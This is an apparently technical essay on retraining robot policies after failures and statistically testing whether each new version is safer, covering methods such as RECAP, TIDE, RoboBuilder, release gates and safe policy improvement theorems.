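Sirius weights its training data so that human takeovers count for half of it. If takeovers make up 5% of the data, each action in them counts ten times. The 15 robot actions before a takeover, about two seconds, get a weight of zero because people need time to react and the mistake is probably among those actions. After three rounds, Sirius had a higher success rate than earlier methods on all four tasks tested, and people had to intervene less. Sirius needed constant supervision, which the same group later reduced with the monitor it retrained together with the policy.

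Sirius ignores the robot's mistakes, but a policy can also learn from them what to avoid. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), from the company Physical Intelligence, introduces RECAP, a method that trains the policy on both good and bad runs. People label each run as a success or a failure, and a second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success. Suppose it predicts 100 steps, and ten steps later it predicts 80. The robot has done 20 steps' worth of work in ten, so the system labels those actions as better than expected. Actions that make less progress than expected get the opposite label, and human corrections always get the good one. The policy trains on all of these actions with the label as an extra input, and engineers set that input to "better than expected" when the policy runs.

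On its hardest laundry and espresso tasks, RECAP more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. It can also target a single fault. One policy often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down, but after two rounds of 600 runs each, without human corrections, it folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time. All these runs used the same shirt, laid flat in the same way. RECAP's scoring rewards only success and speed, so a robot that works near people would also need a penalty for hasty or rough movements.

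In *Training in Deployment*, Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026) shorten the cycle to less than an hour. Their system, TIDE, retrains the policy while the robot works and publishes a new version after every five successful episodes, which the robot loads only between episodes. TIDE labels each block of 50 actions by whether a human or the policy carried it out, and discards blocks that contain both. When the robot runs on its own, the policy is given the "human" label. On a task that involved inserting a screwdriver bit, the robot completed 80% of the task's stages on average with these labels and 65% without them. People had controlled the robot for only 3.7% of the data collection time.

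Gu and colleagues tested whether updating during the session helped by comparing TIDE with a policy that stayed fixed during collection and trained afterwards. In 20 trials per task, TIDE had the same number of successes as the other policy on one task, one more on each of two others, and two more on the fourth. Gu and colleagues call the final performance comparable. The main benefit of updating during the session is therefore that improvements arrive sooner, but several untested versions control the robot within an hour. Where a mistake could injure someone, a team seems to lose little by keeping the policy fixed during collection.

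TIDE also trains only on episodes that end in success and discards the failed ones before upload. A team that wants to learn about hazards should keep the failed recordings, even if it doesn't train on them.

Takeovers happen in the real world, so the data they produce reflect real physics. But the person has to see the danger coming and react in time, which is possible with a slow arm folding towels but not with a quadruped whose foot slides in a fraction of a second. Simulation lets the policy fail thousands of times at no risk, but it only helps if the simulator models the hazard. To handle oil, the factory team will mainly need simulation and laboratory tests. It could use takeovers for slower mistakes, such as choosing a poor route around a pallet.

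### Redesigning the machine as well

Some failures can't be fixed well in software. In *RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, 2026), AI coding agents design small robots to cross obstacles such as steps, ropes and bumps. The designs use toy-like bricks, motors and a 3D-printed part, and the agents write a fixed motor program for each robot. People build every design that succeeds in simulation and test it on a real course.

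Fifteen robots crossed the course in the first simulator, which used public data about the parts, but none crossed the real course in 44 tries. Tyres slipped, joints came apart and gears lifted out of mesh. An agent then requested measurements of the parts. One type of pin, for example, held only 4.5 newton-millimetres of torque, not the assumed 24.5. After the agent adjusted the simulator to match the measurements and videos of real runs, 73% of the designs that passed in simulation at the two easier levels also crossed the real course. At the hardest level, only 42% did.

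Each failure at the easier levels then went back to the agent that had designed the robot. In one case, the video showed spoked wheels spinning against a ridge. The agent lowered the simulated friction between hard plastic and the ridge from 0.39 to 0.30, and the old robot then failed in simulation too. The agent replaced the wheels with a different kind, driven by a worm gear, and the new robot crossed the ridge. One round of redesigns reduced failures from 18 to 5 and raised the success rate to 93%.

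Nehme and colleagues allow only small changes to the simulator, and accept a change only if the old design then fails in simulation as it did on video. If an agent can't work out a value from the video, it can declare a range for it. The redesign then has to succeed in at least three of five simulations with values drawn from that range. This makes the uncertainty about the failure explicit, although a safety team would want a stricter standard than three out of five.

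The 93% figure needs some care because a robot counted as successful if it crossed in any of up to three tries, and the redesigned robots faced the same obstacle that had defeated the old ones. Nehme and colleagues also didn't check each simulator correction against the other filmed runs, so a correction that explains one failure may make the simulator wrong elsewhere. They attribute the gain mainly to the redesigns and did not measure how much the corrections contributed.

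### Forgetting

A neural network stores all its skills in the same weights, so training on new data can overwrite behaviour that the new data don't exercise. Engineers call this catastrophic forgetting. The usual sign is that results improve under the new conditions and get worse under the old ones. The quadruped that learns to walk on oil and then trips on stairs may have this problem.

The main remedy is to keep old data in every round of training. F4R uses the original demonstrations in both of its training stages, and TIDE draws a sixth of its training samples from them. RECAP also starts each round from the same pre-trained network rather than the latest version, because Amin and colleagues found that this helps prevent drift over several rounds. In their box-assembly task, successes per hour still fell after the first round, before doubling after the second.

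Deciding which old data to keep is harder. In two simulated tasks, Liu and colleagues limited the Sirius dataset to 500 runs, out of more than 1,600 for one task and 3,000 for the other. When they discarded the runs with the fewest takeovers first, the policy did at least as well as it did with all the data. But they measured success only on the task the policy was practising. For a robot that works in many places, uneventful runs may be the only record of how it handles stairs or gravel safely. The team should keep some of these runs from each kind of place and test the new version in all of them.

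### Overfitting to the reconstructed failure

A policy can also learn the details of a reconstruction instead of the general hazard. If every simulated oil patch is half a metre wide and lies at the same corner, the robot may learn to shorten its steps at that corner. It will then do well in the reconstruction but slip when oil leaks somewhere else.

Engineers can check whether the training was too narrow by moving the patch, changing its size, or having a different foot reach it first. If success drops sharply, the training was too narrow. F4R's randomisation reduces this risk, but Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the variations can still stay too close to the original failure, and they suggest mixing in some broad randomisation. The team should also reserve a few recordings of the same hazard, preferably from other sites, for testing and keep them out of the diagnosis, reconstruction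 and training.

### Simulators with the same blind spots

If the simulator that trained the old policy lacks a hazard, a new policy trained in it will have the same weakness, even though its simulated results will look excellent. *RoboBuilder*'s first 15 robots are an extreme example. The clearest sign of a missing hazard is that a policy succeeds in simulation but fails on the real machine, which only a real test can reveal.

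A simulator can also rank versions in the wrong order. Yu and colleagues compared simulated and real success rates for 24 policies and found a fairly strong correlation of 0.76. But when they increased the number of demonstrations for stacking bowls from 30 to 50, real success rose from 50% to 80% while simulated success fell from 78% to 51%. A team that relied on the simulator would have kept the worse policy. In another task, hanging a cup on a rack, the best policy succeeded in 80% of real trials and 20% of simulated ones. When a simulator is that much harder than reality, the old policy will fail almost anywhere in it, so its failure in a reconstruction doesn't confirm the diagnosis.

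Engineers can reduce these errors by measuring parts and surfaces directly, as *RoboBuilder*'s agent requested, and by comparing the simulator with real successes as well as real failures. If the simulator can't reproduce a failure with any plausible values, it probably lacks a mechanism. The team should then keep the robot's domain restricted and re-examine the floor, the machine and the event record before training another policy.

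## Testing whether the new version is safer

After retraining, the factory team has to compare the candidate with π_k. Most research on robot learning compares versions by how often they complete a task, but a robot can cause harm while completing a task.

### Success without safety

*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checked simulated runs of 24 robot-arm policies for safety as well as success. It left the tasks unchanged and added safety limits. A run broke a limit if, for example, the robot pressed against furniture with more than 200 newtons, moved a bystander object by more than 5 millimetres, or tilted a carried object by more than 15 degrees. Fifteen policies completed over 90% of their tabletop tasks, yet each broke a limit in 18–28% of its runs. In kitchen tasks, 38–56% of each policy's successful runs broke a limit.

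Some of these violations are trivial, such as a salt shaker moving 6 millimetres, and the simulated scenes contained no people. But policies can rank differently by success rate than by how often they stay within the limits. GR00T-N1.7's success rate was 24.8 percentage points higher than OpenVLA-7B's, but it stayed within the limits in only 72.0% of runs, compared with 77.4% for OpenVLA-7B, so a team choosing between them by success rate would have picked the less safe policy.

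Counting violations alone can mislead. *SafeStage* (2026) points out that a policy may have few violations because it rarely acts, or because it fails before it reaches the dangerous part of the task. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) therefore reports four outcomes: safe success, unsafe success, safe failure and unsafe failure. If a new version turns unsafe successes into safe failures, its success rate falls even though the robot has become safer.

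A count also doesn't measure severity, and *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) notes this weakness in the usual collision rate. Fan and colleagues' severity index scores a 201-newton contact at 0.005 and a 300-newton contact at 0.5. The score reaches its maximum of 1 at 400 newtons, so a crushing contact can score the same as a hard knock.

### Harm per unit of exposure

For a release decision, the basic measure is

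```
harm rate  =  (sum of the severities of all harmful events) / exposure
```

The severities are value judgements. A team might give a scratched wall 1 point, a bruise 20 and a broken leg 2,000, but it should set these numbers before it sees any results. The team can measure exposure in hours, miles or tasks, and the choice matters when a new version works faster. If the quadruped finishes its round in 40 minutes instead of 60 and does the same harm per round, its harm per hour rises by 50%.

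Now suppose the operator also widens the operational design domain. The old version worked only on the production floor, but the new one also works in a warehouse with dry, level floors.

| | Hours per month | Harm points | Points per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, production floor | 10,000 | 20 | 2.0 |
| New version, production floor | 10,000 | 22 | 2.2 |
| New version, warehouse | 30,000 | 12 | 0.4 |
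| New version, both | 40,000 | 34 | 0.85 |

The overall rate has fallen by more than half, but total harm has risen by 70%, and on the production floor the new version is 10% worse than the old one. The rate fell only because the robot now spends most of its time somewhere easier. The team has to compare both versions in the same place to find out whether the new one is safer. Whether the extra 12 points are acceptable depends partly on how often people were hurt when they inspected the warehouse themselves.

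### How many trials a comparison takes

Suppose the old version gets through 18 of 20 test runs without a fall and the candidate gets through 19. The exact 95% confidence intervals, which show the true rates that fit each result, are about 68–99% and 75–100%. They overlap so much that the test says almost nothing about which version is better. If the true rates are p₁ and p₂, each version needs roughly

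```
n  ≈  7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²
```

runs. The factor 7.85 gives the team an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and a 5% chance of finding one in either direction when none exists. To tell 90% from 95%, the formula gives 432 runs per version, and a slightly more exact calculation gives 435. Confirming a drop from 60% to 50%, like the one Yu and colleagues saw on one task after an update, would take nearly 400.

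When failures are rare, the comparison between versions depends on how many failures the team sees. If the old version fails at a rate r per run and the new one at half that rate, the team needs about 47/r runs of each version to detect the difference, enough for the old one to fail about 47 times. If the old robot falls in one run in 10,000, that means 470,000 runs per version.

The new version may not fail at all during testing. If its true failure rate is r, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − r)^n, which drops to 5% when r is about 3/n. After 300 runs without a failure, the team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. This shows an improvement only if the old version's rate was higher than 1%.

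A team should require evidence that the new version isn't worse than the old one by more than a stated margin. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because small tests rarely find one, and the teams that tested least would find it easiest to release. Suppose both versions have a true success rate of 95% and the margin is two percentage points. The team then needs about 1,470 runs of each version to give the new one an 80% chance of passing, if the team accepts a 5% risk of passing a version that is two points worse. Even with this requirement, small losses within the margin can add up over many releases.

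### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

If a team runs 20 trials, checks the result, and runs 20 more when it is unclear, the real error rate rises above the stated 5%. Each check is another opportunity to mistake random variation for an improvement.

*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents a test called STEP that lets a team check the results after every trial. The team first chooses a maximum number of trials and an acceptable risk of a false claim, say 50 trials and 5%. For each stage, a computer then calculates how likely every possible pair of success counts would be if the new policy were no better than the old one. It marks the pairs at which the team may stop, so that in this example the total risk of a false claim grows by at most 0.1 percentage points per trial and never exceeds 5%.

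A two-armed robot folded a towel using the same policy after 10,000 and after 80,000 training steps. It succeeded in 56% of 50 trials with the earlier version and 92% of 50 with the later one. The sequential test STEP would have stopped after 19 to 23 trials per policy, depending on the maximum number of trials chosen. Two older sequential tests did about as well here, but STEP did better in harder comparisons. Over three simulated tasks, it needed 392 trials per policy, up to 32% fewer than the 554 and 578 needed by the older tests.

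Even with STEP, detecting a small difference can take many trials. A policy called Octo put a carrot on a plate in 68% of 100 trials when other objects were seldom in view, and in 59% when they appeared more often. STEP reached no decision. Snyder and colleagues calculate that if those were the true rates, the test would have needed about 500 trials per setting. The experiments they cite typically used 10 to 60.

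STEP accepts only success or failure as a result. Its successor, N-SCORE, also accepts partial credit. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, developed it with Matni and Pappas of the Pennsylvania project. The team grades each run from 0 to 1 and keeps a running score, which starts at 1. After each pair of runs,

```
score  ←  score × [1 + ξ × (new grade − old grade)]
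```

where ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that the method sets from earlier trials. If the new policy is no better, the score doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore stop and declare an improvement when it reaches 20. N-SCORE needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests with a fixed number of trials, and up to 50% fewer than sequential tests that use only success or failure.

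These savings mostly disappear when a team compares the versions by how often they fall and falls are rare. In nearly every pair, neither version falls and the score doesn't change. When only the old version falls, the score can at most double, so it takes at least five such pairs to pass 20. If the old version falls once in 10,000 runs, getting five takes about 50,000 pairs, even if the new one never falls. The team can get an answer sooner by measuring something that varies in every run, such as how close the robot came to tipping over, but it then needs separate evidence that this measure predicts falls.

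### Fixed and newly broken scenarios

In simulation, a team can run both versions through the same scenarios, with the same starting positions and disturbances. For example, the old version might fail 100 of 1,000 scenarios and the new one 80.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 860 | 40 |
| Old version fails | 60 | 40 |

The candidate has fixed 60 scenarios and broken 40. McNemar's exact test, which *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) uses on paired runs of navigation policies, uses only these 100. If the versions were equally good, each of the 100 would be as likely to be a fix as a break. A split at least as uneven as 60 to 40 would then occur 5.7% of the time, so the result just misses the usual 5% threshold. If the team had tested the versions on two separate sets of 1,000 scenarios, the same totals would have been weaker evidence, because equally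 good versions would differ by at least this much about 12% of the time.

Pairing helps most when an update changes the outcomes of few scenarios. If the candidate had fixed 22 scenarios and broken two, the totals would still be 100 and 80, but chance alone would produce a split that uneven only about once in 28,000 tests.

Engineers should inspect the 40 broken scenarios whatever the test result. The test gives every scenario the same weight, even though the 60 fixes might prevent only harmless stumbles on oil while the 40 new failures are falls down stairs. The mix of scenarios may also be unrealistic, because a team that has just spent a month on oil probably has far more oil scenarios than the robot's normal work would justify. If the 40 share a cause, such as the shuffling gait, the team may be able to fix it before release. People on site may also be relying on the old behaviour, for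 example by standing below a robot that has never fallen on those stairs.

Chance may explain the results in some of the 40 scenarios. Suppose the robot has an even chance of failing in each of 80 difficult scenarios. Running the *same* version twice, with different random disturbances, would then produce about 20 apparent fixes and 20 apparent breaks. The team should therefore run both versions several times in each of the 40 scenarios before it looks for a cause.

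### Where new errors appear

Researchers who study classifiers call such new errors negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of all test cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. In the example, this rate is 4%. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports that retraining on old and new data together raises accuracy but still causes many negative flips. Keeping old data in the training set, the main remedy for forgetting, therefore does not reliably prevent regressions.

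Engineers could do much less testing if they could predict negative flips, the cases that the old version handled correctly but the new one gets wrong. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that these flips can affect cases the model handled with high confidence as well as borderline ones. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no universal signal for predicting which individual cases a language model will handle worse after an update. Neither study tested robots, but both are a reason not to limit retesting to the cases that look doubtful.

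Retesting only the hardest cases doesn't work either. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes simulated autopilots that passed a critical test and then failed less critical versions of it. This happened much more often with end-to-end systems than with modular ones. Engineers also can't safely test only the part they changed. According to *Regression Testing Optimization for ROS-based Autonomous Systems* (2025), traditional regression testing assumes that the effects of a change stay local, but in autonomous robots they don't. For example, changing a robot's gait also changes how its camera shakes.

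A fixed set of scenarios can miss regressions, so some teams actively search for regressions. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) varies traffic, road layout and conditions such as visibility to find cases where two versions of a driving system respond most differently. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) starts from one known failure and generates variants with the same root cause. After an update, engineers rerun all the variants to see whether the fault has disappeared, weakened or persisted.

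### Wearing out a test suite

In *ReSkill* (2026), a software agent revises a robot's programs and tests each revision on a fixed set of layouts. Across ten tasks, average success on those layouts rose from 30.0% to 86.2%. The harder tasks took between 25 and 69 versions. Much of the gain in success is probably real, but after 69 attempts on the same layouts, the final score is no longer an independent measurement.

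Choosing the version with the best test score can make its success rate look much higher than it is. Suppose a team tests 69 versions on 50 scenarios each, and every version has a true success rate of 80%. If chance affects each version independently, the best score will be about 92% on average, but the version that earned it will average 80% on new scenarios. The gap is usually smaller in practice because similar versions tend to fail the same scenarios. It can grow if engineers study each failure and adjust the next version to avoid it.

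Eventually every candidate passes every scenario, and the suite can no longer distinguish between candidates. It is still worth running because it will show whether an old fault has returned. But the team needs a different set to estimate how often the robot will fail in scenarios it hasn't seen.

*Reconstruct, Practice, Go Real* (2026) evaluates a self-improving robot agent on 22 tasks, with ten held-out starting conditions for each. Failures on some tasks never lead to revisions, so the agent can't learn from them directly. But some of those tasks still count in the regression check that each candidate version must pass, so over many rounds the process can favor versions that do well on them.

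A stricter arrangement gives the hidden scenarios to people outside the development team, who report only "pass" or "fail". If the gate requires 300 hidden scenarios without a failure, a candidate with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing. If the team can submit ten such candidates and release the first that passes, the risk of releasing one could approach 40%. Requiring 530 scenarios without a failure reduces that risk to about 5%. This calculation doesn't hold if the developers learn which scenarios a candidate failed, because they can then design the next candidate around those scenarios. Once the team has used a hidden scenario to diagnose a fault, it should move that scenario to the ordinary suite and replace it with a new one.

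### A release gate in simulation

Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, built a release gate for robot arms that pick up and place objects. A policy passes only if it meets five limits at once:

- at least 92% successful grasps;
- no collisions;
- at most 3% dropped objects;
- no more than 1.1 times the baseline's average time;
- no more than 1.2 times the baseline's rate of missed grasps.

Kim first used a scripted controller to map where failures occur. Two types of arm each made 10,000 simulated attempts, spread evenly over conditions such as the object's weight and position. One of them then made another 10,000 in the conditions where it had succeeded 30–70% of the time, since a small change there can decide the outcome. The extra runs only slightly improved a model that predicts failures, from 0.754 to 0.780 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Kim also gives a formula for the friction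 at which half the attempts fail. The formula yields 0.82 for a 1-kilogram object, but Kim reports 0.62 in the accompanying text, so a team should repeat the calculation before basing an operating limit on either figure.

Kim then tested seven learned policies on 68 scenarios. None succeeded in any scenario, while a scripted controller succeeded in all 68. One of the seven, a fine-tuned version of GR00T N1.6, had scored 97.65% on LIBERO, a standard benchmark that runs in a different simulator. Kim attributes the gap to the change of simulator, but the scenes, object shapes and camera positions also differed, so the experiment can't show how much the simulator contributed. Still, the result shows that a policy with a near-perfect score on one test can fail every scenario in another.

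The scripted controller's perfect score also depended on the choice of scenarios. On the same type of arm, scripted control succeeded in only 33.3% of the 10,000 evenly spread attempts. Even if the 68 scenarios were a random sample of the robot's work, 68 runs without a collision would show only that the collision rate is probably below about 4%.

Kim also combines several measures into a score out of 100. The fine-tuned GR00T scored 49 without picking up any objects, because it finished quickly and never collided. The scripted controller scored 76. A team should keep the five separate limits and ignore the combined score, since it lets speed compensate for failure.

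A simulator used for a release decision has to be right about the *difference* between two versions. It can underestimate both success rates and still rank the versions correctly, but even small errors in the two rates can reverse the ranking. The team can test the simulator on pairs of earlier versions already compared on the real robot. The simulator that ranked two bowl-stacking policies in the wrong order would have failed this test.

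### How much the old version's record counts

Daniels and Tudor (2022) argue in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* that a reliability claim is valid only for the version tested, so a new release means repeating the experiment. On this view, an operator couldn't count a million miles without a serious accident towards the next version. Daniels and Tudor also doubt such claims for a single version. A program that can't handle 29 February could run for 35,040 hours from 1 March 2016 without failing, then fail on 29 February 2020. Even if all the faults found are fixed, ten thousand hours with ten failures are weaker evidence of reliability than ten thousand hours with none, because more faults probably remain.

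Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, consider it too strict to discard the old record completely. A small change can ruin a system's reliability but rarely does, so the record is still relevant, though it is hard to decide how much it should count. They use conservative Bayesian inference, in which an assessor makes only a few statements that the evidence can support, such as "I am 90% sure that the new version is no worse than the old one." The method then calculates the worst result consistent with those statements and the test data.

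*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako et al., 2020) gives an example in which an assessor is 99% sure that the old version fails on at most one demand in 1,000, and 90% sure that the new version is no worse. Before any tests, the worst-case expected failure rate of the new version is 11%, because the assessor's doubts leave room for a version that always fails. This falls to about 0.5% after ten tests without a failure, and to about 0.1% after 1,000. Further successful tests don't lower it, because the assessor has never ruled out that both versions fail exactly once in 1,000 demands. To get a lower rate, the assessor has to justify some belief that the old version is much better than that, or even perfect. Perfection is hardly credible for a learned driving policy, though it may be for a simple reactor shutdown system.

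Littlewood and colleagues also warn against updating the old version's estimated failure rates with the new version's test results, even when the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse. This method is too optimistic, although it seems cautious. As a simplified example, suppose the old version's failure rate is equally likely to be 1 in 10 demands or 1 in 10,000. After 100 tests of the new version without a failure, the method nearly rules out the higher rate and gives an expected failure rate of about 1 in 9,700. But if the old version was bad, the update may have improved it only from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100. Such a version is more dangerous here than one that still fails once in 10 demands, because it has a 37% chance of passing all 100 tests. Allowing for this possibility raises the expected failure rate to about 1 in 360.

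Using the old version's record doesn't always reduce the testing needed. In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, an assessor who is 90% confident that the new version is an improvement needs 100,000 failure-free runs to support a failure rate of about 1 in 8,800. A standard calculation that ignores the old version requires only 40,394. In another example, an assessor who is certain of the improvement needs 100,000 runs, while the standard calculation requires 175,000. These comparisons are rough because their conservative method bounds the average failure rate, while the standard one gives a 99% confidence limit.

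Salako and colleagues found that lengthening a car's safety record in one city can eventually increase the testing it needs in another. Their example is a driverless car that moves to a new city, but the same mathematics applies to a new version in the same city. The operator wants 95% confidence that the car causes at most one fatal accident per 100 million miles. Showing this from fatality-free miles alone would take about 300 million. If the operator is already 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than that, the conservative method requires 75.5 million. With strong confidence that the new city is no more dangerous, a long record from the old city can reduce the number further, in some cases to zero. But as the old record keeps growing, the miles needed in the new city start to rise again, without limit. This is because the operator assumes only that the car is *probably* no worse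 there, so it could still be excellent in the old city and poor in the new one. The stronger the evidence that the car is excellent in the old city, the more this possibility dominates the worst case.

Other work relaxes some of the assumptions. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends the method to driving records that contain a few failures, and *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) addresses the objection that successive tests aren't independent. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a scheme in which an operator deploys in stages to limit early risk while evidence accumulates from failure-free driving.

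An assessor still needs a way to judge how confident to be that an update is an improvement. For bug fixes, Salako and colleagues suggest looking at how often similar fixes have made a system less reliable. A robotics team could do the same with its own releases. If 3 of its last 30 retrained policies were less safe than their predecessors, it might start with 90% confidence that the next one will be at least as safe as its predecessor. But to identify those three, the team would have needed large tests, and the method was supposed to make such tests smaller.

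Retraining can also cause forgetting, so the factory team should test the new gait's fall rate from scratch. The team can reuse the old record for the robot's motors and joints only if the new gait puts no more strain on them.

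## What can be proved about a series of updates

A release test compares one candidate with one predecessor, but an operator may release dozens of versions over a robot's life. Much of that testing would be unnecessary if a theorem showed that every round of retraining leaves the policy at least as good as before. A few well-known theorems seem to come close to this. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) points out that safety guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure in the problem statement. Before relying on such a theorem, a team therefore has to check what it assumes and what exactly gets better.

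### DAgger finds one good policy

Suppose the factory team trains a policy to imitate a skilled operator steering the quadruped by remote control. The operator never lets the robot drift towards the edge of a stair, so the recordings don't show how to step back from one. After one small mistake, the policy is in a situation it never trained on and is likely to make another. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that a policy that errs in a fraction ε of the situations the expert meets can make up to T²ε mistakes in T steps. With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, that is 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if the errors didn't compound.

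Their method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), starts from the expert's own runs and then repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the situations it gets into.
2. Ask the expert for the right action in each of them.
3. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train the next policy on everything.

After the last round, the team tests all the policies and keeps the best one.

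The loss measures how much a policy's actions differ from the expert's in the situations the policy itself gets into. Ross and colleagues prove that after enough rounds, at least one policy in the sequence has a loss at most slightly above ε_N, the loss of the best single policy in hindsight for the data from all N rounds. The proof uses the fact that training on all the data so far is a "no-regret" method, which means that the average loss over the rounds approaches ε_N or falls below it. At least one policy must do as well as that average.

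The policies can still get worse from one round to the next. Suppose five successive policies have losses of 0.30, 0.10, 0.25, 0.05 and 0.20. The average is 0.18 and two of the policies are below it, which is enough for the argument. But the loss rose twice, and the newest policy has four times the loss of the one before it.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. Policies trained only on the expert's laps didn't improve with more laps, because most were very similar. DAgger's policy almost never fell after five rounds, and never after 15. But its early versions had to make mistakes for later ones to learn from, and the game puts a fallen kart back in the middle of the track without penalty.

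The theorem requires a strongly convex loss, roughly one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. The loss for the kart's simple linear controller meets this condition, but the loss for a deep neural network generally doesn't. The expert must also be able to name the right action in every situation, including the motor commands for a robot that is already sliding.

Mistakes must also be recoverable. The bound on the robot's extra cost is roughly u × T × ε_N, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. u is small if the expert can correct a wrong turn within a few steps, but if one wrong step makes the robot fall down the stairs, u can be as large as T, and the bound again grows with T².

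The theorem also doesn't identify the good policy. The team has to find it by testing, which takes very many trials when failures are rare.

### Conservative policy iteration takes small steps

Policy iteration, a standard method in reinforcement learning, repeatedly estimates which action in each state leads to the highest long-run reward, then switches to those actions everywhere. A switch never makes the policy worse if the estimates are exact, but if they are wrong by up to ε, it can lower performance by up to 2γε/(1 − γ). Here γ is the discount factor, a number just below 1 that sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 0.99, the loss can be as large as 198ε.

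Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by making each change small. Their conservative policy iteration blends the old policy with the proposed one, π′:

```
π_new  =  (1 − α) × π_old  +  α × π′
```

At each step, the robot follows π′ with probability α and the old policy otherwise. Let A be the average advantage of π′, meaning how much better its actions are than the old policy's in the states the old policy visits. If α is small, the robot still visits mostly the same states, so A remains a good estimate of the advantage. The gain grows in proportion to α, while the possible harm from reaching other states grows roughly with α². If R is the largest reward per step, choosing α = (1 − γ)A/(4R) guarantees a gain of at least A²/(8R).

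The steps are tiny. With R = 1, γ = 0.99 and A = 0.1, α is 0.00025, so the robot takes one action in 4,000 from the proposed policy. The guaranteed gain is 0.00125 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Kakade and Langford prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, *every* update in the series is an improvement. In each round, the algorithm estimates A from enough runs that the risks of a bad estimate, added over all rounds, stay below δ. It stops when it finds no large enough advantage, after at most 72R²/ε² rounds, where ε is now the permitted shortfall in finding the best π′. For ε = 0.1 and R = 1, the limit is 7,200 rounds.

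This is the kind of statement an operator wants, but it applies to an average over starting states that the engineers choose. They must be able to place the robot in those states at will, which is easy in a simulator and mostly impossible in a factory. The starting states should also be spread widely, so that the robot learns about places it rarely visits. Kakade and Langford conclude that, in general, not every update can also improve performance from the robot's real starting states. The quadruped could therefore improve at every update on the simulator's mix of starting states while getting worse on its nightly round.

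Blending also has a practical drawback. In the racing game, Ross and colleagues tested SMILe, which similarly builds up a random mixture of policies. After 20 rounds, its kart still fell off the track about twice per lap, partly because the mixture sometimes chose a bad action at random.

More recent work has not removed the main difficulty. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) explains that steady improvement holds in the tabular setting, where the algorithm stores a separate value for every state. Robots have far too many states for that, so they use neural networks to approximate the values, and the errors often push the updates in the wrong direction. The paper's method kept a lower-bound guarantee in classical control tasks and did at least as well as the methods it was compared with, but these tasks are much simpler than controlling a legged robot among people.

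### Proving an improvement from recorded runs

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents an algorithm that uses recordings of earlier policies to decide whether to return a new one. The user sets a floor for performance and an accepted risk δ. The algorithm uses a fifth of the recorded runs to choose one candidate and the rest to calculate a lower confidence limit on its performance. If the limit is at or above the floor, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution, and the old policy stays in use. The probability that the algorithm returns a policy below the floor is at most δ.

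The recordings show what happened under the old policy, so the algorithm has to reweight them. It multiplies the result of each run by

```
weight = product over steps of
    (probability of the recorded action under the new policy
     / its probability under the old policy)
```

On average, this weighting gives the new policy's performance. But if the new policy is 10% more likely to take the recorded action at each of a run's 100 steps, that run's weight is 1.1^100, or about 13,800, so a few runs can dominate the estimate. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) cites a result that the amount of data such methods need grows exponentially with the length of the task.

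Recordings of the old policy provide no evidence about actions it never took. The quadruped's π_k never shuffled across oil, so its logs contain no evidence that shuffling works. The algorithm's estimate for a shuffling policy would therefore be too low, which errs on the safe side but also prevents the algorithm from approving the repair.

Thomas and colleagues tested the method on Mountain Car, a standard simulated problem in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Their most cautious version found an improvement after 900 runs, or 400 with a better way of choosing the candidate. A version that relied on statistical approximations needed as few as 50. They also tried conservative policy iteration on a 4 × 4 grid, where it needed more runs than they plotted to make even one change.

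The guarantee compares the new policy with the floor, which in these experiments was the estimated performance of the *initial* policy. Suppose the initial policy scores 80 and the first update scores 95. A second update that scores 81 is above the floor but loses 14 of the 15 points gained. The user can raise the floor after each release, but then has to estimate the latest policy's performance well enough to set it.

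Laroche and colleagues compare the new policy directly with the baseline, the policy that collected the data. Their method, SPIBB, counts how often each action appears in the data for each state. If an action appears fewer than N times in a state, the new policy must take it there with the same probability as the baseline. For the other actions, it may shift probability towards those that look best. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's expected return falls below the baseline's by at most some margin. The proof bounds the error in the parts of the estimated model that the policy uses to depart from the baseline.

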